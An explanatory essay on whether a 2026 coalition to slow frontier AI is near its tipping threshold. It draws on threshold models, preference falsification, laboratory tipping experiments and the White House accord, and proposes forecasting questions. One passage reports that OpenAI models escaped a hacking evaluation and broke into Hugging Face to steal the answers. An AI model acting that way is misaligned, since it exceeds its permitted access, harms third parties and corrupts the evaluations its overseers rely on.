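# How to judge whether a coalition to slow frontier AI is close to its threshold

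## The coalition to slow frontier AI and the idea of a threshold

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a handful of others. During 2026 a mixed group, including the heads of some of these companies, asked frontier developers to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities must improve more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call. By then, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement to the US government. State legislators and campaign groups also made their own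 demands.

Most of this support is conditional on others slowing down too. Conditional support can stay flat for a long time and then grow very fast, because each new member may satisfy somebody else's condition. Some observers think this rapid growth is now starting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says that momentum for a pause or a pacing mechanism "has reached a historic tipping point". "Tipping point" has a fairly exact meaning in the social sciences, and a claim that one has been reached is much harder to establish than it sounds.

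### Pacing, pause and prohibition

"Slowdown" covers three demands, and many people who support one of them oppose another.

Pacing means continuing development at a limited rate. Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep building models but take long enough over each one to align it (make its behaviour match what its developers intend) and add safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The employees who signed the statement ask for less. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require.

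In June 2026, Anthropic argued for a pause, meaning a temporary stop, but only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026).

A prohibition is a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at practically every intellectual task. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the best-known demand for one in October 2025. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported that over 50,000 people had signed the demand, including five Nobel laureates.

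These camps disagree openly. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees who signed the July statement, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, collects remarks from signers, including an OpenAI employee who is "not in favor of stopping" and promises to fight any pause that threatens to become permanent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity, by contrast called the statement "softpedaling". Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause or slow AI made little sense at the time, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

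According to thezvi, the July statement drew so many prominent names because its drafters distinguished pacing from pausing, and preparation from action. That is probably right, and it is a good reason not to add the lists together and count the 1,200 people who want someone to design a brake and the 50,000 who want a ban as one coalition.

### Why developers wait for one another

A developer that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of slowing and may improve safety very little, because its rivals carry on. According to the employees' statement, every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow unilaterally. Nolan reports that outside experts also expect a company acting alone to lose ground to less cautious competitors. Developers therefore want a neutral, government-backed body that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the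 same time. Axios notes that US companies and officials also fear an American slowdown would give China the lead. Amodei's plan closely follows this logic, in that Anthropic commits on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, while limits on the rate of progress wait for coordination across the industry and then between governments.

An incident in July 2026 made carrying on look riskier. OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion driven "end to end" by an autonomous AI system. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible and called the event "unprecedented" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*).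 The damage was small, but nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, and Amodei warned that more capable models with the same disposition could have done catastrophic harm.

According to Axios, Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. So developers do sometimes stop alone, at least when the problem is their own, but this doesn't show that they would accept a lasting slowdown. Axios calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, even if the other has already slowed. If that described AI developers, a developer would have no reason to join the coalition however many others had joined, and there would be no threshold.

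Anthropic describes different preferences. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* reproduces a passage in which the company expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and there were a way to verify it. A developer that means this would rather slow down with its rivals than race ahead after they have slowed. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it makes sense to ask how many others must slow down before such a developer would join them.

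### Granovetter's hundred people

The answer will differ from one participant to the next. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a theory on that difference in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He objected to prisoner's-dilemma accounts of crowds because they give everyone the same preferences. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to apply equally to strikes, voting and walking out of a boring lecture.

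Imagine a hundred people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and in the end all hundred riot.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Yet the crowds differ only in one person's threshold, which raises the average from 49.50 to 49.51.

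A few rows of arithmetic show where the altered crowd gets stuck.

| Number already rioting | People with thresholds at or below that number, original crowd | The same, altered crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

In the altered crowd, one person riots and no one else joins. If a second person had joined for any reason, even by mistake, a third would have followed, then a fourth, and so on until a hundred people were rioting.

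The uniform ladder of thresholds is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25. When thresholds cluster tightly around that average, the riot stops at about six participants or fewer. When the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, passes roughly 12.2, the number of participants jumps to nearly a hundred. The average is still 25, but the wider spread puts enough people at the low end for the riot to grow until it meets the thresholds of the many people near the middle. A poll that measured only the average willingness to join would give the same result just before the jump and just after it.

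Chance adds to the difficulty. Suppose a city's population has the uniform ladder of thresholds, and crowds of 100 people form from it at random. Granovetter calculated that 37 percent of such crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 percent would contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So in about half of the crowds, at most one person would riot, even though all the crowds come from the same population.

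Some of this fragility comes from the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed that assumption. In their simulations, people become more likely to act as participation nears their threshold, but they may act before it is reached or hold off after it. A little of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability. The effect is stronger in bigger groups, which suggests that it could make the spread of a petition among thousands of employees more predictable. It helps much less in a coalition of half a dozen companies, where one missing member can still leave a gap in the sequence of thresholds that no other company happens to fill by joining early.

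### The coalition threshold

Granovetter's rioters respond to the number of people already in the street. Companies and legislators mostly respond to the number they expect to join, but the same mathematics covers both cases. Let F(x) be the number who would join if everyone expected x to join. If F(x) is smaller than x, fewer join than expected, so people lower their expectations and support shrinks. If F(x) is larger than x, more join than expected, so people raise their expectations and support grows. The coalition threshold is the point where the graph of F crosses the diagonal y = x from below. This equilibrium is unstable, because the coalition shrinks if expected participation is slightly below it and keeps growing if expected participation is slightly above it. In the altered crowd, the threshold lies between one and two rioters.

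In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran drew such curves for political revolutions. In one example, the crossing is at 50 percent. If people expect 45 percent to back the opposition, its support falls to zero, but if they expect 55 percent, it rises to 80 percent and stays there. In another example, the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, and the crossing has dropped to 20 percent. A movement can therefore get closer to its threshold without gaining members, because the threshold can fall. If the tools that the AI employees ask for worked, they would also lower the threshold, because a developer that could verify its rivals' conduct would risk less by joining and might settle for fewer partners.

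Kuran also drew a case with no crossing, in which no surge of expectations, however large, could start anything. Anyone who says a coalition is near its threshold is therefore assuming it has one.

The threshold model needs two adjustments to fit real coalitions. First, some people will never join, whatever the others do. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, therefore divide a population into those who certainly act, those who might, and those who certainly will not, so even a successful cascade does not reach everyone. Second, it often matters who has joined as well as how many. In Granovetter's example, a person with a threshold of 50 percent sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100. If everyone counts equally, the person does not join. But if 15 of the person's 20 friends are rioting and each friend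 counts double, the weighted share of rioters is 52.5 percent, and the person joins. A frontier developer probably gives one or two close rivals far more than double weight.

### Why personal thresholds stay hidden

Personal thresholds are latent, meaning that they exist but cannot be observed until people act, so no one can simply draw the curve and read off the crossing. Wiedermann and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to measure each person's threshold without prior assumptions about people's traits and social ties. Even the people themselves may not know what they would do in a situation that has not yet arisen.

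Kuran added a social reason he calls preference falsification, in which people publicly state a view other than their private one because of the rewards and punishments attached to the public one. In his model, each person weighs the reputation a public position would bring against the discomfort of betraying a private belief. People who want change keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, and their silence makes it continue to look weak. Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the country was stable and the Shah secure. As late as the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive it.

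An engineer at an AI company whose pay and friendships depend on fast progress could be in a similar position, and so could a legislator with AI investment in the district. But Kuran set out to explain revolutions that surprised everyone, so we can learn little from his cases about how often hidden discontent leads to no revolution. People may stay silent whether or not most of them privately favor slowing AI. Preference falsification can also inflate support. As the Shah's defeat became more likely, many of his supporters switched to Khomeini's side, and some people who now endorse pacing may likewise be joining the side they expect to win.

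The theory fits companies less well. In Kuran's theory, no single citizen can affect the outcome, whereas a single frontier developer can decide it. A company that conceals what it would accept is more likely to be doing so to bargain, because if it named the weakest terms it would accept, it could expect to get exactly those.

### The events of 2026

On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems, on 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had caused it, and on 28 July the employees published their statement. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers in a letter to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei published his essay the same month. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September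 six US companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, and that by mid-October a public campaign named Team Human had begun to demand an international agreement to slow AI.

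## Deciding what would count as reaching the threshold

People who agree about everything that happened in 2026 can still disagree about whether the coalition is near its threshold, because they may define the threshold differently. One may mean that the leading companies sign a joint document, and another that they train fewer or smaller models. Anyone making a testable claim has to state what act counts as joining, whose participation matters, how to count it, and by what date it must happen.

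An observer should decide what would count as reaching the threshold before looking at the evidence. The threshold can't be observed directly, so the observer has to watch for a visible event that would probably follow from crossing it. Someone who picks that event after reading the news will tend to pick one that suits a conclusion they have already reached. For example, after six companies sign an accord, an optimist can decide that signatures were always the test, while a sceptic can decide that only a law would have counted.

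### The act

Each act has its own threshold, because how many others a company wants to see join first depends on what it would give up by joining. A company might sign a statement as soon as one rival does, but refuse to cap its training until all its rivals have. A coalition can therefore be well past its threshold for statements and have no threshold for caps.

Of the acts that could count as joining the coalition, a public statement is the easiest. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all spoken in favor of slowing down, so a count based on statements would already have included most of the leading US developers.

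Outside inspection is a greater burden because a company has to show its models and records to people it does not control. But a company can pass every inspection without slowing its AI development. Anyone defining the threshold also has to choose which stage counts, because promising to hire an auditor, hiring one and receiving a finished assessment may be many months apart.

A developer may delay a release while still using the model internally and training its successor. Companies also delay products for ordinary commercial reasons. A delay is better evidence of a slowdown if the company had announced a release date and says publicly that it moved the date for safety.

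A cap on training comes closest to what most people mean by slowing down. Such a cap is usually set as a number of arithmetic operations per training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties but does not forbid larger runs. Developers could still find better methods under a cap, so capabilities could keep rising. Amodei wants to slow the improvement in capabilities itself, and he expects that "progress will still seem fast" afterwards. If he is right, pacing could succeed without outsiders noticing any change, and a definition based on whether AI seems to be slowing would miss it.

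A law is the easiest act to verify, because it has a text and a date. A federal law also has to clear the vote thresholds in Congress. Passing a law counts as reaching the threshold only if the law slows AI development, which a statute that only requires audits does not do.

### The members and the counting rule

The simplest rule is a head count, in which every developer counts equally. A weighted count gives more weight to developers with more computing power or more capable models. The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that five developers hold 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 percent of the computing power used for frontier training (these numbers are invented). If the three smallest join, the coalition has 60 percent of the developers but 40 percent of the computing power. If the two largest join instead, those percentages are reversed.

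A weighted count suits the purpose better, because a slowdown that leaves out the biggest developer may not slow the frontier much. But it is harder to carry out, because companies do not publish full figures for their computing power and the ranking of models by capability can change within weeks. The definition should therefore include the weights, or name the publication that will supply them, when it is first written.

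The third possible rule is that every member of a pivotal set must join. For a lasting slowdown, the set might contain the leading US developers, the US government, and the Chinese developers and government. Anthropic's conditions for a pause in June included developers in more than one country, and many developers want governments to verify that everyone complies. Under this rule, the least willing member determines how close the coalition is to its threshold. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) described the president's refusal at the start of October, despite progress at a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. If both governments are pivotal, that refusal matters more than any number of new signatures from American companies.

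People can easily abuse this rule by adding countries to make the threshold look unreachable, or by leaving out China to make it look close. A reasonable safeguard is to include a member only if another participant has made its own joining conditional on that member's. Researchers can look for such conditions in the wording of company pledges, but the wording may not be conclusive, because an American developer that now insists on Chinese participation might accept less once its American rivals had slowed down.

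### The deadline

A claim that the coalition is "near" its threshold can never turn out false unless it includes a date. How far away that date should be depends on which act would count as reaching the threshold. Companies can sign a statement within days, but an outside assessment takes longer and a treaty usually takes years. If a company can reverse the act, the definition should also state how long the act must last. Otherwise a developer that stopped training for a weekend would count. So would OpenAI, whose chief executive said it paused its training after the July breach.

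### Agreements that contain their own threshold

Some agreements state how much participation they need before they take effect. Article 21 of the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty adopted in December 2015, required at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The treaty would enter into force 30 days after both conditions were met. To prevent arguments over each country's share, the negotiators used the emissions figures that countries had reported by the day of adoption.

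Observers could track progress almost exactly. In August 2016, the countries that had ratified accounted for only about 1 percent of emissions. China and the United States joined on 3 September and together added about 38 percentage points. By 21 September there were 60 parties, enough to meet the required number, but their share of emissions was still about 48 percent. India added 4 points on 2 October. Three days later the European Union and several of its members took the total past 55 percent, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November.

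A weighted rule can also make one country pivotal without naming it. The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36.1 percent, declined to ratify. Russia had 17.4 percent, and the remaining industrialised countries together had only 46.5 percent. Observers knew that the treaty depended on Russia, and it entered into force in February 2005, three months after Russia ratified.

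The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact applies the same idea to US presidential elections. States that enact it promise their electoral votes to whichever candidate wins the most votes nationwide, but only once the member states together hold a majority of the electoral votes (270 of 538). Maryland enacted it first, in 2007. Maine's enactment in April 2024 brought the total to 209 electoral votes, held by 17 states and the District of Columbia. Anyone can update that total by checking which states have acted since.

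An observer knows where a written threshold is, how far away it is and which combinations of members would reach it, but has to estimate all of this for a latent one. Writing the threshold down also makes it safer to join early. A state that enacts the compact gives up nothing until enough others have enacted it too, so it has less reason to hide its willingness or wait for someone else to move. An AI developer that slows down first gives something up immediately, whether or not others follow.

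However, knowing how many votes the compact still needs doesn't show how likely it is to get them. Every state that had joined by April 2024 voted for the Democratic candidate in both 2020 and 2024, so the last 61 electoral votes may be much harder to get than the first 209. The count can also change when no state joins or leaves. After the 2020 census redistributed electoral votes among the states, the members' total fell from 196 to 195.

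Reaching a written threshold does not mean that participation will sustain itself. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target and has no penalty for missing it. The United States has left the agreement twice. It stayed legally in force both times, but we can infer very little about emissions from that. Anyone who drafts a similar clause for AI would still have to ask whether members would keep slowing down after it took effect.

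### The White House accord as a test case

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how much the definition matters. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026, along with the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chip company Nvidia (Jensen Huang). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

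The accord's title is misleading. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order of the same day that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The accord therefore covers frontier models in general, and a question about "an international agreement on superintelligence" would need to exclude documents that use the term only to mean AI.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to prevent its models from breaking into other systems. An internal team must check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must also assess them. An independent board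 committee must receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

The accord contains no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. It sets no limit on how fast anyone may train or release models, although Webindia123 notes that the summit followed suggestions from technology executives to slow the pace. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Mascellino reports that, for now, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

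Suppose that somebody had written this definition in the summer: by the end of 2026, at least five frontier developers will jointly promise to let outsiders assess their safety controls. The accord passes, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all signed. Now replace the promise of assessment with a promise to limit the pace of training, and leave everything else alone. The accord fails completely. Other choices of act give these results:

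| Act that counts as joining | Does the accord qualify? |
|---|---|
| Joint statement in favor of slowing down | No, its commitments concern safety controls |
| Promise of outside inspection | Yes |
| Completed outside inspection | No, signing only promises one |
| Delayed release | No |
| Cap on training | No |
| Law | No, it only mentions the possibility |

Small differences in the wording of the membership rule matter too. The accord would not meet a definition that required the chief executives of all five frontier developers to sign, because Brockman signed for OpenAI instead of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The accord has six members if the rule counts "AI companies", but five if it counts only frontier developers, because Nvidia mainly supplies the chips that the others use.

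The US government is harder to classify. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump said of the accord, "I signed it as president", but his signature did not legally bind anyone. If the government's role in a slowdown is to hold every company to the same rules, it has not joined the coalition.

People close to the accord judged it by different standards on the day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Amodei, who told reporters that the accord was only "a start", with the Trump adviser David Sacks, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both can be right. If the aim was for the companies to take charge of their own safety controls, they had agreed to do so, but the accord did not provide the slower progress Amodei had asked for.

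The accord is at best weak evidence that a slowdown is near. Every signatory could keep all its promises without delaying any model. The companies also signed at a meeting with the president, so we can infer little from their signatures about whether each was waiting for the others. But pacing would need outside evaluators, and a company that has already admitted them would have less to do before joining a real limit.

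The promises have become easier to check since then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the six companies. The task force in the headline is probably the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 31 January as the date for minimum oversight standards. If the companies meet all these dates, they will have made progress on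 inspection but not on slowing development.

Stan's list of companies has SpaceX where the September lists have xAI, because SpaceX now owns xAI. A definition that names companies should therefore specify what happens when one of them is acquired.

### Three model questions

The three questions below apply these choices to inspection, pace and the coalition's growth, and a forecaster can give each one a probability. In all three, a company that takes over a named developer's frontier models replaces that developer on the list, and only information published by the deadline counts.

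1. **By 30 June 2027, will outside organisations have completed assessments of the safety controls at four or more of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI?** A company counts if it or the assessor has published the assessor's name and a statement that the assessment is complete. The assessment must have begun after 29 September 2026, and the company may not own any part of the assessor. Hiring an auditor is not enough.

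2. **By 31 December 2027, will OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have been under limits on frontier training or release for the same 90 consecutive days?** Each limit must be public, must date from after 1 January 2027 and must include a number, such as a maximum size for training runs or a minimum wait before release. It may come from a law, a contract or the company's own promise. A promise that still depends on an unmet condition does not count. Each company must also have named at least one training run or release that it postponed or reduced because of the limit, which rules out limits too loose to matter.

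3. **If the answer to question 2 is yes, will at least two of Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot adopt limits of the same kind within the following 180 days?** The period starts on the day after the 90 days end. The same requirements for publication, a number and a named postponement or reduction apply, but no minimum duration does. A company that already had such a limit before the period started does not count, and neither does one that adopts a limit because a law requires it. If the answer to question 2 is no, this question is void.

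## Testing whether an indicator can reveal hidden thresholds

To put a probability on any of those three questions, a forecaster has to use indicators such as pledges, signatures, bills and poll results to judge how willing companies and people are to act. An indicator helps only if it would probably look different when a coalition is close to its threshold than when it is far away, and many would look much the same in both cases.

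### Six tests

1. What does the act cost the person who takes it? People who would never give anything up can still make a free gesture.
2. Does it state a condition? A condition is the nearest thing to a direct report of a personal threshold, even if the person is bargaining.
3. Is the person pivotal? Support from someone nobody is waiting for may leave everybody else's conditions unmet.
4. Do we know the denominator? A thousand signatures are impressive if 2,000 people saw the petition, and much less so if 100,000 did.
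5. Could the number have risen with no change in willingness to act? Organisers can collect more signatures just by contacting more people.
6. Does it move before the event or with it? An indicator that rises only once the coalition is already growing gives no warning.

Few indicators pass all six tests. The companies that signed the White House accord were probably pivotal members and came from a known pool of developers, but signing required little sacrifice and they stated no condition. Acts that require more sacrifice can come too late to help a forecaster. A company that halts a training run has shown real willingness, but other companies may already be halting theirs by then.

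### The likelihood ratio

The tests help sort indicators, but they don't show how much a piece of evidence should change anyone's mind. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the coalition is near its threshold, divided by the probability of seeing it if the coalition is not. If the ratio is 1, the evidence shouldn't change anyone's mind. "Near" here means the coalition will take a defined action by a stated date.

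Suppose we had records of 100 past campaigns, of which 20 were near their thresholds and 80 were not. These numbers are invented:

| Signal | Seen in the 20 campaigns near their thresholds | Seen in the 80 others |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter with famous signers | 18 | 60 |
| A member delays a product and publicly gives the campaign's cause as the reason | 8 | 4 |

The letter appears in 90 percent of the near campaigns and 75 percent of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 1.2. Of the 78 campaigns with a letter, 18 were near, so seeing a letter raises the probability that a campaign is near only from 20 percent to 23 percent. We learn almost nothing from the letter because most failed campaigns had one too.

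A delayed product appears in 40 percent of the near campaigns and 5 percent of the others, a ratio of 8. Of the 12 campaigns that had one, 8 were near. So a signal can be strong evidence even when most near campaigns lack it. The absence of a common signal can also be informative, since only 2 of the 22 campaigns without a letter were near.

The hard part in practice is the second column. Historians and journalists write mostly about movements that succeeded, so we have a fair idea of what happens before success and a poor idea of how often the same things happen before nothing. (A forecaster can also multiply the ratios of several signals, provided they are independent enough.)

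### Why revolutions surprise the people in them

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran argued that the 1989 fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments surprised even the people who brought it about. He cited a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, in which 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had totally surprised them and only 5 percent said they had expected it.

Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, meaning that people hid their real views in public. Dissatisfied East Germans knew their own feelings, but they could not see how many neighbours shared them or how little it would take for those neighbours to protest. If he is right, a survey asking every participant whether a revolution was coming would have produced a bad forecast even if everyone had answered honestly. AI employees could be just as wrong about whether their colleagues would ever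 support a slowdown, whether they sincerely doubt it or are sure of it.

He also warned about hindsight. Once a revolution has succeeded, people have good reasons to say they opposed the old government all along, and historians find plenty of evidence of discontent. That evidence may have been equally plentiful in years when no revolution occurred.

Political scientist Susanne Lohmann was more hopeful about what outsiders can learn. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), she studied the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which grew from several thousand people in late September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October and several hundred thousand by early November. She treated turnout as a signal, because each person who marches makes public part of their private experience of how bad the government is. Onlookers discount the committed opponents, who would march anyway, and notice how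 far the crowd exceeds the size they expected. When apparently ordinary people turn up in large numbers, others conclude that discontent is wider than they had thought.

On Lohmann's account, how much a protest's turnout reveals depends on how risky it is to attend. Many of those who marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 feared that the security forces would shoot, so their presence revealed more than a crowd of the same size would have once marching was safe. For an AI petition, this suggests asking whether the signers include people whom nobody expected to sign, and what they risked by signing.

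Kuran's and Lohmann's accounts can be reconciled, because turnout can reveal hidden thresholds, but only after some people have acted. In Leipzig, the first large marches came about six weeks before the Wall opened. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) objected to theories of this kind. He thinks information is worth studying but "too narrow" to be the only focus, and that people who build such models can ignore the histories of actual movements and organisations. The objection seems fair for AI developers, because their decisions also depend on investors, contracts and governments, which a count of supporters would not capture.

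### Tipping in the laboratory

Revolutions are rare and have no control groups, so researchers have tried to produce tipping in experiments. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known result. The researchers set up ten online groups of about 20 people. In each round, participants worked in pairs to name a picture and earned money if they chose the same name, so each group soon settled on one. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. The rest of the group switched to the new name if confederates made up at least about 25 percent of the group, and kept the old one if the share was smaller. In one case, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

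This is good evidence that tipping points exist, at least in conventions of this kind. But the participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and the researchers chose the size of the minority and made sure that it never gave up. The experiment shows what a committed minority can do once it exists, but not whether one will form.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) let the minority form by itself. They divided 1,020 students into 54 experimental societies, most of them with 20 members. In each period, the computer paired people at random, and each person chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, people's payoffs changed until everyone would have earned more from green. Anyone whose choice differed from their partner's paid a penalty,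 which was largest when few others had switched. The first people to choose green therefore lost money, even after most of the society wanted to change.

The researchers calculated a tipping threshold for each society, which is the share of people who must have switched before switching benefits even someone who thinks their own choice will not influence anybody. The threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p, where b is the extra benefit of the preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty. It is 43 percent when the benefit is 14 percent of the penalty, and 30 percent when the benefit is 40 percent of the penalty. Some people switch earlier because they expect their example to speed up the change. Simulations suggested that enough people would do this to reach any threshold below about 35 percent, but not a higher one.

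Each condition had six societies:

| What the researchers did | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Raised the benefit of changing | 30% | 6 |
| Lowered the penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Let participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Used smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
| Gave faster information about others' choices | 43% | 1 |
| Rewarded people for leading the change | 43% | 3 |
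| Publicised what most people would prefer | 43% | 4 |
| Held a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 |

The model correctly predicted the result in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows. That is impressive, although the researchers had estimated two of the model's parameters from the same experiment's data. They partly addressed this by fitting the model to half of the conditions and predicting the rest. The model also gave the right result for every group in the experiment by Centola and colleagues.

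The remaining rows are less encouraging for a forecaster. If we count the baseline, 36 societies had a tipping threshold of 43 percent, and 16 of them changed. Knowing the threshold was not enough, because people's expectations of one another mattered as well. Faster information may even have done harm, since it let would-be leaders see sooner that almost everyone was still choosing blue. (The same researchers' later summary, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, gives ten changed societies out of twelve for the poll and the publicity together, where the working paper has nine.)

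The experimenters also set the benefit and the penalty themselves and knew how preferences would shift over time, while nobody knows these things about the coalition to slow AI. They told participants about the shift in order to remove the problem Kuran described, in which people misjudge what others want. The experiment supports the threshold model as a description of how people behave when somebody knows the payoffs, but an observer of AI companies would have to guess the payoffs.

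Another difference is that most proposals to slow AI involve a long gap between supporting the change and the change taking effect, because governments or auditors would first have to build the means of checking compliance. Gërxhani and Bruggeman (2015), in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, found that groups often kept a norm they disliked when there was such a gap. Talking to one another helped people coordinate on what to do now, but not on what to do later.

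### Why the 25 percent figure does not transfer

A news report that two of six leading developers support a slowdown does not show that the coalition has passed the 25 percent tipping point. One reason, though not the only one, is that the experiment behind that figure used students and pictures.

The confederates in the naming game stuck to their choice whatever the other players did. A developer that will slow down only if its rivals do belongs to the group a committed minority has to win over. If every supporter of a coalition sets that condition, the committed minority is zero percent, however many supporters there are.

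The payoffs also differ. Once a group has adopted a new name, nobody earns more by going back to the old one, but a developer might gain a great deal by racing ahead after its rivals have slowed. A slowdown that starts to spread could therefore still reverse. Centola and colleagues expect the critical share to vary with the setting, and in the formula that Andreoni and colleagues used, it changes with the benefit and the penalty.

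A percentage threshold is also hard to apply to so few companies. One company in six is 17 percent and two are 33 percent, and which two they are matters far more than the percentage. *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, a press release from the Annenberg School for Communication, suggested that committed minorities might reduce energy use or sexual harassment at work. In those cases, many people at least influence one another's everyday behaviour. A handful of companies, each with its own board and one or two rivals it watches closely, is much less like the experiment.

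### How group size affects prediction

How predictable a cascade is depends heavily on how many people are in it. Macy and Evtushenko use the term "predictability paradox" for the way a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the whole group easier to predict. They replaced Granovetter's strict thresholds with a smooth curve, so a person whose threshold is 30 percent has an even chance of acting when participation is at 30 percent and, in one version of the model, about a 12 percent chance when it is at 20 percent.

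They then simulated groups of 100 with thresholds in the range where Granovetter had found outcomes most erratic. With strict thresholds, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With the smooth curve, every group reached full participation, usually within 25 rounds, because someone always acted early enough to bridge a gap between thresholds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds. In groups of ten, however, the results still varied widely after 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 27 for strict thresholds.

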